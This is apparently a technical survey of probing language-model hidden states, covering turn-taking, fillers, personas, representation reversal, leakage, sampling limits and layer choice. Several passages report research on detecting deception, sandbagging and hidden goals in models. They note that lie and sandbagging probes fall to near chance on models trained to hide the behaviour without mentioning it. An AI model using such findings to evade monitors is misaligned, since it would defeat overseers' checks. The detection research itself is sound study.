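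The bias also lowered two of the four sets of probe scores, those for predicting the end of speech from the speaker's states and a change of speaker from the listener's. Riera and colleagues trained a new probe for each condition, so unfamiliar data can't explain the drop. The scores may have fallen because a probability of 0.55 makes the next step close to a coin toss, which no probe can predict reliably.

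A probe can read this information accurately even if Moshi does not use it to take turns. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives stronger evidence of use, because it changed the hidden states and measured the effect on behaviour. When a user interrupts, the states take about seven or eight time steps to move from speaking to listening patterns, and the model often misses the start of the interruption. Adding a vector associated with listening made the shift immediate. It also recovered 92% of the understanding Moshi had lost at the start of interruptions, and 94% for a related model, PersonaPlex.

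Speech models can use cues that a transcript lacks. According to *The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking* (2026), speech representations encode the melody and rhythm of a voice separately from its words, and turn-taking models built on these representations can rely on either when the other is disrupted.

### Listener signals and fillers

Linguists call listener signals such as "uh-huh" backchannels, and hesitations such as "um" fillers. Written text contains few of either. In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on transcribed English and Japanese conversations, which contain many of both. They examined the models' hidden states and generated text before and after fine-tuning.

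Their main method was clustering, which uses no labels. For each of the 15 most frequent expressions in a language, they collected the last-layer hidden states at its occurrences and let the k-means algorithm sort them into groups. The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. For one occurrence it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups run into each other.

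Wang and colleagues tested the generated text by having each model continue two turns of a real conversation, then measured the share of words that were listener signals or fillers. To check general ability, they also trained linear probes to classify dialogue acts, such as statement, question or acknowledgement. The table gives the English results before and after tuning on next-token prediction. The silhouette scores are for hidden states computed with the neighbouring turns as context.

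| Model | Silhouette score | Signals and fillers in text (%) | Dialogue acts, probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.183 → 0.291 | 4.29 → 18.61 | 45.4 → 51.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.157 → 0.292 | 5.33 → 9.19 | 45.3 → 42.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.149 → 0.311 | 6.68 → 17.43 | 56.6 → 55.7 |

In all three models, tuning made the clusters in the hidden states more distinct and increased the signals and fillers in the replies. The number of different expressions also rose, from 73 to 83 in Llama-3. In one example, two people describe elections as a choice between two evils. The untuned Llama-3 continues with an encyclopedia-style explanation of the phrase, while the tuned version says that it always seems to be that way and asks about another issue. The share of signals and fillers rose in Japanese too, from 0.31% to 7.57% of characters for Llama-3 but only from 0.27% to 0.54% for Qwen-3.

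For Llama-3 and Qwen-3, the team used LoRA on attention weights only. If the decoding settings were the same before and after, the change in the text must therefore have come through the hidden states. (The one way around this is that the team added special tokens to the vocabulary, which could have brought newly trained rows into the output layer.)

The last column repeats the contact-center pattern, but in models whose hidden states had clearly changed. The linear probe tested for dialogue acts, which were the wrong property for detecting this change. Its accuracy rose by about 6 points in Llama-3 and fell slightly in the other two models. If Wang and colleagues had run only this probe, they might have concluded that tuning had done nothing useful to Qwen-3, even though its clusters had sharpened and its replies contained nearly twice as many signals and fillers.

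The clustering result also has weaknesses. Nobody labelled the groups, so a higher silhouette score does not necessarily mean that the model separates a confirming "yeah" from a hesitant one. Wang and colleagues also placed a special marker on each side of every signal and filler. The tuned models were trained with this marker and the untuned ones were not, which may partly explain why the tuned models' clusters were sharper. More fillers are an improvement only up to the rate at which people use them, and the comparison does not include that rate.

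### Personas, and two ways to look for them

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied several methods to the same hidden states and got very different results. They wrote 30 personas that differ in formality, expertise, emotion and field of work. Three chat models each played every persona four times on each of five topics, so each model produced 600 conversations, with 15 replies in each. The researchers saved the hidden state at the last token before each reply and tried to identify the persona from it.

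One method was a linear probe with 30 classes. Another was nearest-neighbour search, which labels a new state by a vote among the ten most similar labelled states. It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two states, as is very common in work on language models.

A cosine-similarity search and a linear probe can disagree about the same hidden states. Suppose each state has two numbers. The first is 10 if the conversation is about cooking and −10 if it is about money, and the second is 1 for a cheerful persona and −1 for a blunt one. A cheerful persona talking about cooking has the state $(10, 1)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.98 to a blunt persona talking about cooking, $(10, -1)$, and −0.98 to a cheerful persona talking about money, $(-10, 1)$. The search therefore picks the wrong persona, because the topic mostly determines the angle. A linear probe can ignore the first number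 and identify the persona correctly every time from the second.

The table gives AUROC for the deepest layer that Sun and colleagues probed in each model. For the third row, they first reduced each state to the ten directions that mattered most to the linear probe. For the fourth, they used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each state to the ten directions with the most variation.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
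|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine search | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Cosine search, probe's directions | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cosine search, PCA directions | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The linear probe finds a good deal of information about the persona in the vectors from Qwen and Mistral, but a researcher using only the cosine search would conclude that these models have almost no representation of it. PCA makes the problem slightly worse, as it would in the example, where it would keep the topic and discard the persona. The gap between the two methods is smaller for the sentiment of single sentences, where the linear probe led the cosine search by only 0.03 to 0.09, compared with about 0.2 for personas.

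The probe's scores also depend on the amount of data. On the easier task of identifying the persona's emotion, cutting the data from about 9,000 hidden states to 1,000 lowered AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.62 for Qwen. The gap between the two models grew from 0.21 to 0.30 even though neither model changed.

High scores here may be weak evidence about the personas themselves, because a probe could succeed by recognising the wording of the persona descriptions. A system prompt gives the description at the start of every conversation, and the same 30 descriptions occur in the training and test data. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the personas led to different behaviour, and they make no claim about it.

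They tested whether personas remain as easy to identify later in a conversation. They used the data from all turns to fix ten directions, then ran the cosine search within them at each turn. From the first turn to the fifteenth, AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 in Llama and from 0.73 to 0.68 in Mistral, but stayed at 0.64 in Qwen. The drops in Llama and Mistral both exceed 0.03, the limit the team had set in advance for calling the scores stable.

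How much a model's persona drifts seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked drift in three larger models by projecting their hidden states onto one direction that distinguishes the usual assistant persona from other roles. Drift away from the assistant persona was most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while the models generally stayed close to it in coding conversations.

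### When a direction changes its meaning

A probe trained at one point in a conversation can become very inaccurate later, even if the property can still be read from the hidden states. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Google's chat model Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They followed each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the hidden state at the answer token. They then trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones.

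They summarise the probe's performance with a margin, which adds up the differences between its scores $\phi$ for the true answer $a^+$ and the false answer $a^-$ to each question $q$:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big].$$

If the true answer to one question scores 3 and the false one scores −3, the question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the probe gives the false answers higher truth scores overall.

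A very short prompt, which announced that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, was enough to produce this reversal. The probe then classified false answers as true, and a similar probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed too. Perhaps the first probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that worked with and without the prompt.

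They then gave Gemma two conversations that other sources had supplied, presented as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The improved probe still worked on general questions after both conversations, but on questions about the subject of the conversation its margin turned negative. Gemma's own answers shifted in the same way, as the percentage of correct answers shows:

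| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

(The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, which is one reason for including the chakras conversation.)

This happened even though Gemma had not written the conversation, and the result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, the representation switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the states follow the role the model is playing, rather than a lasting change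 in its knowledge. The shift was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the weak effect of stories. They used sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many separate features. They found that personas the model played kept a core of features associated with the ordinary assistant, while characters in stories it told did not. A story character's claim may therefore have less influence on what the assistant says afterwards.

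Suppose a probe trained on single turns predicts a yes/no property with 95% accuracy on opening turns and 5% on late ones. The 5% accuracy means that the hidden states of late turns still contain the information, but with the sign reversed, so a new probe trained on late turns could reach 95%. Averaged over both, the original probe scores 50%, which looks as though the hidden states contain nothing about the property.

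Probes retrained at every turn score 95% throughout, so they don't reveal the reversal. If a base model's representation reversed in long calls and a tuned model's did not, the retrained probes would score the same on both models. The original probe, applied unchanged to late turns, would distinguish them, so both tests are worth running.

The reversal can also affect interventions. Just before Gemma answered, Lampinen and colleagues pushed its hidden states along a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely. The same push made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation but worked as usual after the consciousness conversation. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and customer-service calls may cause much smaller shifts.

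### Labels of the input and events in the conversation

The input text determines some conversational properties, such as who is speaking or whether a turn is a question. A capable model can often represent these before any tuning on conversations, so there may be little for tuning to improve. Probing for them is still easy to get wrong. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise whether a token came from the user, the assistant or another source, and left out the tags that mark the speaker because a probe could have relied on those. It also accepted only probes that worked on real conversations without having been trained on any.

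Other properties depend on the history of the conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used probes to detect from a turn whether the person had been persuaded. Probes trained with the preceding conversation classified 91% of turns correctly, compared with 68% for probes trained without it. A model that keeps better track of a call should do better on properties like this.

A probe can also be used to predict what the model will do next. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looked for features of a whole reply, such as its length, in the hidden states of the prompt. These features are closer to what annotators judge, but probes can't always predict far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict exact future tokens in general text. Their accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. Broad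 features of a reply are probably a better target for probes than its exact words.

A probe may also predict behaviour well for a trivial reason. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied prompts in which the system's instructions conflict with the user's, and tried to predict which the model would follow. A classifier that used only a description of the prompt, such as the type of instruction, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A probe of hidden states has to beat that figure before its score is evidence about the model's internals.

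A probe for a future event may still show no difference between models, as with the turn-taking probes on Moshi. The event also has to be one that tuning could plausibly change. Suppose a researcher is probing two models that summarize customer calls. Whether the agent has yet kept a promise made earlier in the call has the same answer for both models. But whether a model's upcoming summary will leave out a refund depends on what that model writes, so the same call can have a different label for each.

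## Choosing the text and the property to predict

The contact-center study ran the models on text they had not written and trained probes to predict labels that did not depend on what the models would write. These choices made a null result more likely.

### Fixed text and own text

Fixed text comes from people or another model, and every compared model receives it unchanged, so any difference between the models' hidden states comes from their weights. The drawback is that the models don't generate any text of their own. If the tuned model would reply to a customer with "I've issued the refund" and the untuned one with "I'm sorry to hear that", a probe on the customer's message doesn't examine the hidden states at either reply.

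Probing a model on its own replies captures the hidden states that occur during generation, and collecting them takes little compute. In a decoder-only model, later tokens cannot affect the hidden state at an earlier one, so a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply reproduces the states from generation, apart from rounding. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) collects states from long reasoning traces this way. But when two models are compared on their own replies, they process different words, so a probe may respond to the wording rather than to anything that tuning changed in the model.

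Fixed text is most informative when the probe and the model's answer concern the same property. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models and their post-trained versions the same statements, some of them negated, and asked whether each was true. Although linear probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. The contact-center study found a similar mismatch, but its probes tested for properties such as pauses and speakers, while its annotators rated summaries. In Laubrock's experiment, the probes and the answers were both about whether a statement was true, so the base models must have contained the information without using it properly.

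Laubrock also asked models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples to otherwise identical tuning data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. Results from probes on the texts themselves changed little, so tuning can greatly change what a model does with a text while barely changing the probe results for that text.

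The source of the text matters for training a probe as well as for testing it. Kirch and colleagues (2025) compared probes for eight behaviours, trained either on the model's own responses or on responses from elsewhere. Using other responses reduced performance by an amount that varied by behaviour, and they expected probes for deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) to transfer worst. Changing the subject area reduced performance more than changing the source of the responses. Training on other text can also make the labels less clear. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained sandbagging probes on transcripts from Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker than the models under test, so its honest attempts may already look like underperformance.

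A large and varied training set may overcome much of this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant makes a statement that it has reason to believe is false. Most of the models they probed had written none of these transcripts. They tested the probes on AI agents' own actions, looking for steps towards a hidden task that the user had not requested. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that judged the actions from the text. The strongest probes were not linear, though. On Kimi K3, one of the largest models, linear probes reached 0.89 and more complex probes reached 0.98.

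### Having each model read both models' replies

A crossed design combines the advantages of fixed text and each model's own text. Suppose an untuned and a tuned model each summarize the same 200 calls, and annotators mark whether the call supports each summary sentence. Both models then process both sets of summaries, with each summary accompanied by its call. For each model, the team trains one probe on sentences from both sets, using some of the calls, and tests it on the remaining calls, scoring each set separately.

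Here are three invented outcomes, in AUROC:

| Reader and text | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model reads its own summaries | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Untuned model reads the tuned model's | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model reads the untuned model's | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Tuned model reads its own summaries | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first and last rows cover the hidden states that each model computes as it writes. These rows show 0.70 and 0.80 in both outcome 1 and outcome 2, so a team that collected only them could not tell the two outcomes apart. In outcome 1, both models score the same on the same text, so the tuned model's sentences are easier to classify. In outcome 2, the score depends on which model reads the text, so tuning made the property easier to predict from the hidden states. In outcome 3, comparing the models on their own text shows no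 difference, although each model scores 10 points lower on the other's summaries.

The second row also tests whether the untuned model's hidden states distinguish good sentences from bad ones in summaries that the model would rarely write itself. If they do, the model's weakness is probably in producing such sentences. The third row tests whether a probe can detect the errors in the untuned model's summaries from the tuned model's hidden states.

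The design fails if the probe can succeed by recognising the author. Suppose the tuned model wrote 80% of the supported sentences and 20% of the unsupported ones, and the two classes are equal in size. A probe that detects only authorship is then right 80% of the time. Authorship can be very easy to detect. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's averaged hidden states to separate the model's short news summaries from human ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.992 even without the article in the prompt. Two versions of one model may be harder to tell apart, but balancing the labels within each author's text is still safest. Hollinsworth and colleagues took a similar precaution. Where their training data included transcripts a model had generated itself, they added others it had not generated, so that authorship would not reveal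 the label.

### When the wording gives the answer away

The reply may also state the property being predicted. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to predict whether a 2.6-billion-parameter model would solve logic puzzles from its hidden states before the line that begins "FINAL ANSWER". A later check found that 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written rather than predicting whether it would reach one.

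Kirin therefore repeated the test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its chosen tokens. Given a correct and an incorrect reply to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, although this rests on only 73 pairs. A language model that Kirin trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the words themselves contained much of the signal.

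*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour, such as a system prompt that requests it or reasoning in which the model describes it. Removing this text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

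A researcher can filter out revealing text in two ways. The first is to let the model read everything and discard the hidden states at the revealing tokens, but later states may still contain the information because attention carries it forward. The second is to delete the words and run the model again. This prevents the words from affecting later states, but it may also change the behaviour under study. For example, if a system prompt told the model to underperform, its later states will differ when that instruction is missing. Probes that average over the whole reply need particular care, because one revealing sentence can affect the average.

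The effects of removing words can be hard to interpret. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious requests fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words. But a score so far below chance means that the ranking had reversed, as it did for the truth probe on Gemma, so it doesn't show that the information was lost.

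Leakage can hide a real difference between two models or create a false one. On fixed text that states the property, both probes may score close to 1 even if the models differ. On text that each model generated itself, one model may state the property more often than the other, which makes its probe's task easier. For example, a tuned model might put "Next steps:" above every list of next steps.

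The clearest test uses replies whose wording contains no clue to the property being predicted. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

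Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more training data and a small transformer as the probe. They tested seven of these trained models and one of their own, and AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It could not have relied on the wording, because the same denial was labelled true for one model and false for the other. Probes can therefore detect information that is not in the text, but not reliably, since AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths.

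### Predicting the coming reply

A probe can also use the hidden states of the prompt to predict a property of the coming reply. The text is then the same for every model, and the reply can't leak the label because the probe doesn't see it. However, each model has its own labels, since they depend on its replies.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried this with four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They predicted six attributes:

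- the length of the reply in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal the model would introduce into a story (four classes, so chance is 25%)
- which option it would choose after explaining its reasoning (five classes, 20%)
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct (two classes, 50%)
- whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim (two classes, 50%)

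The probes beat chance on all four classification tasks, and their predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones. They also worked on prompts from a different dataset of the same kind, though they predicted length and step counts less accurately there. The probes were small nonlinear networks, and Dong and colleagues reported the best combination of layer and network size for each task.

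The tuned models gave better predictions than the base models, especially for length and number of steps. Nathan and colleagues were looking for this kind of difference. However, Dong and colleagues gave the tuned models plain instructions and the base models a few worked examples, and the replies that supplied the labels also differed. The higher scores may therefore come from the prompts or from more regular replies.

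Linear probes can do this too. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) applied a probe to one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. The probe made a prediction only when it was confident. For 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, it predicted whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were right. Other probes could sometimes predict whether a reply would break a required format. Prediction was harder for longer replies, and probes failed to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be correct. Refusals and format errors resemble what a contact center might want to predict, such as whether a summary will omit a refund.

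Even a successful prediction may depend little on anything specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes predict a model's correctness better from its own hidden states than from another model's. It used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave them the same questions. On the full test sets, a model's own states generally predicted its correctness no better than another model's states did. The models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe could often succeed by recognising hard questions. On questions where two models differed in correctness, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

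The same check would work for call summaries. If the untuned model's hidden states predict the tuned model's omissions as well as the tuned model's own states do, the probe is probably detecting which calls are difficult. Simpler features can also partly predict the outcome. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted correctness better than chance, and removed the linear effect of length from every number in the hidden state before training the probe.

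### The limit that sampling sets

Suppose a model responds to "My router keeps dropping the connection" with a clarifying question in 60% of samples and with advice in the other 40%. The prompt's hidden states are the same every time, so a probe has to make the same prediction every time. It can do no better than always predict a question, which is right 60% of the time. In general, if a reply has the property with probability $p$, no probe of the prompt can predict single replies to it with an accuracy above

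$$\max(p,\, 1-p).$$

Scores pooled over many prompts can hide this limit. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all runs of a task get the same score. On about 80,000 real runs, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

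They also probed hidden states after the agent had taken between one and ten turns, when the text differed from run to run. The average AUROC within tasks was only 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, so even after these early turns, the probes barely separated the runs that would fail from those that would succeed.

The limit can also create a false difference between two models. For example, model A might ask a clarifying question 40% of the time on half of the prompts and 60% of the time on the other half, while model B's rates are 10% and 90%. Both models ask a question in half of all replies, and a perfect probe predicts the exact rate for every prompt.

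| Best possible score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single replies | 60% | 90% |
| $R^2$ for rates from 5 samples | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| $R^2$ for rates from 50 samples | 0.68 | 0.99 |

When scored on single replies, the probe looks far better for model B, although it is perfect for both models. A tuned model is likely to resemble B, because tuning, like a lower temperature, usually concentrates probability on fewer replies. The decoding strategy can therefore change a probe's score by changing the labels, even though the hidden states of the prompt stay the same.

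The remedy is to sample many replies to each prompt and predict the rate. Dong and colleagues, who used only greedy replies, suggest averaging over about ten samples. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimated the rate at which a model solves a problem as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is correct}].$$

An estimated rate is itself noisy. At a true rate of 60%, its standard error is 22 percentage points with 5 samples and 7 with 50. If the true rates vary between prompts with variance $V$, even a perfect probe can explain only this share of the variance in the estimates:

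$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{V}{V + \overline{p(1-p)}/K}.$$

For model A, $V$ is 0.01 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, which gives the 0.17 and 0.68 in the table. Comparing two models therefore requires enough samples for the less predictable one.

Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated success rates from 50 samples per problem for the smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. On competition maths problems, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated rates was 0.64 for two Qwen models. For GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as they raised the amount of reasoning. A predictor that used only the words of the problem scored between 0.25 and 0.47. The GPT-OSS and Qwen scores are hard to compare because, when the true rates are equally spread out, using 5 samples instead of 50 lowers the highest correlation a predictor can be expected to reach.

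Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but its labels don't record how strongly the model prefers a question. Greedy labels also aren't always easier to predict than labels based on the majority answer among five samples. Lugoloobi and colleagues say they generally are, but on maths, AUROC was clearly higher for greedy labels in only one of three models, at 0.84 compared with 0.76 for majority labels. The second model had 0.79 for greedy labels and 0.80 for majority labels, and the third had 0.68 and 0.85.

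A probe can get past the limit if it is applied partway through the reply, because each sampled token changes the probabilities of what follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens after which one final answer suddenly became very likely in GPT-3.5's output. The chance that the router reply contains a clarifying question might rise from 60% before the reply begins to 98% after "Could you tell me", but by then anyone could predict the question from those words. Probing is most useful before such a phrase, with each prefix labeled from many continuations of it.

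## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the classifier

After choosing a text and a property, a researcher has to choose a layer, the tokens whose hidden states to use, and a classifier. Each choice can change a probe's score by more than the tuning did in the contact-center study, which used only the last layer.

### Why the last layer is a special case

In a decoder-only model, the last hidden state at each position is used only to produce the logits for the next token. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured how this prediction develops across the layers of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear map to adjust the hidden states so that the model's output layer could predict the final token from them. They also applied the output layer to the unadjusted hidden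 states.

In the first fifth of the layers, the adjusted states gave the final token as the top candidate at 20% to 35% of positions, compared with about 1% for the unadjusted states. In the middle layers, the adjusted figure rose to about 56%, while the unadjusted figure reached only 3% to 10%. In roughly the last fifth, the unadjusted figure jumped to between 30% and 50%, and the updates that each layer adds to the hidden state grew up to ten times larger and concentrated on fewer directions. The last layers seem mainly to convert an existing prediction into the form that the output layer uses, although Lombardo and colleagues did not test this by changing the hidden states. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that the second half of the layers mostly refines the current prediction and has little influence on later predictions.

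Information about the speaker or the customer's problem may survive all this, because each layer adds its output to the previous layer's state. But large components of the state that help predict the next token probably make it harder to find with a few thousand training examples.

### What layer sweeps show

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe at every layer and compares the scores. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models on 32 tasks of classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

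Comparing the last layer with the best of the others is a little unfair, because if 24 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last would come first in only one task out of 24. But the middle layers also did better when Skean and colleagues averaged each layer's score over all 32 tasks, which chance is unlikely to explain.

Their results for image models suggest that middle layers do best when a model is trained to predict what comes next. AIM, which learned by predicting the next part of an image, peaked in the middle like the language models, while four models trained in other ways improved steadily up to the last layers. The last layer of Flan-T5's encoder doesn't predict the next token, so it may be a better place to probe than the last layer of Llama. It may not be the best layer, though, since middle layers also did better in the encoder model BERT.

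The choice of layer can matter much more when the test data differ from the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a model's answers were. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one. On data like the training data, probes on a middle layer scored 0.58 and probes on the last layer 0.52. On other datasets and tasks, the middle layer averaged 0.27 and the last layer 0.06. A team that trains and tests its probes on retail calls might therefore see little harm in using the last layer, and discover the much larger gap only when it uses the probes on logistics calls.

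Middle layers may not always be best for text the model generates itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* that, in Qwen3-14B, middle layers worked best for prompt tokens but late layers did well for generated ones. Stacey and colleagues also probed generated tokens, but their probes still worked best in the middle layers. The two studies measured different things, so it is safer to run a sweep across layers than to rely on either result.

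### Selecting a layer without the test set

A sweep of 32 layers gives 32 chances to get a lucky score. To avoid this, the researcher picks the layer on validation data, which neither the training nor the test uses, and then scores only that layer on the test data. If $M_s$ is the score at layer $s$,

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}, \qquad \text{reported score} = M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}.$$

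An invented example shows how picking on the test data can reverse a conclusion:

| Layer | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Choosing the layer by validation score gives layer 16, which scores 0.01 below the last layer on the test set. Someone who chose the layer with the highest test score would report layer 12 and conclude that it beats the last layer by 0.02.

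*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) measured this bias in models of brain recordings. Picking the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it changed whether the selected layer beat the output layer. The bias may be smaller in language models, where neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on the paper's correlation measure.

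If labelled data are scarce, cross-validation on the training set can replace a separate validation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the training data into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. It then uses the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC.

The validation data also have to resemble the data the probe will run on. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes. Both probes were weak or close to chance in most of the tests.

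The best layer to probe differs between models, as *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found in a sweep of eight. A comparison of a base model and a tuned one should therefore use the same procedure to select a layer for each. Using the tuned model's best layer for both would give the tuned model an advantage.

### One token or an average

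A 200-token summary has 200 hidden states at each layer, but a simple linear probe takes a single vector as input. Pooling reduces the many hidden states to one vector. The most common pooling rules take the last token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all the tokens.

In a decoder-only model, averaging hidden states over the prompt mixes those of late tokens, which can reflect nearly all of the prompt, with those of early tokens, which reflect almost none of it. This is less of a problem in an encoder.

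Stacey and colleagues compared six rules on the middle layer, again for predicting how reliable an answer is:

| Hidden states used | Data like the training data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Average of prompt tokens | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.33 | 0.07 |

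The first two rules perform equally well on familiar data but differ on other data. Including the prompt in the average removes nearly half the score on familiar data and most of it on other data.

Wang, Isola and Cheung give further evidence for averaging over generated tokens. They gave 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and saved the last-layer hidden states for 128 generated tokens. They also ran the actual pictures through DINOv2, an image model, and used CKA to measure whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to pictures that DINOv2 represented as similar.

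| Pooling over generated tokens | CKA with the image model |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.411 |
| Maximum of each number in the vector | 0.351 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 |
| Best single token | 0.291 |

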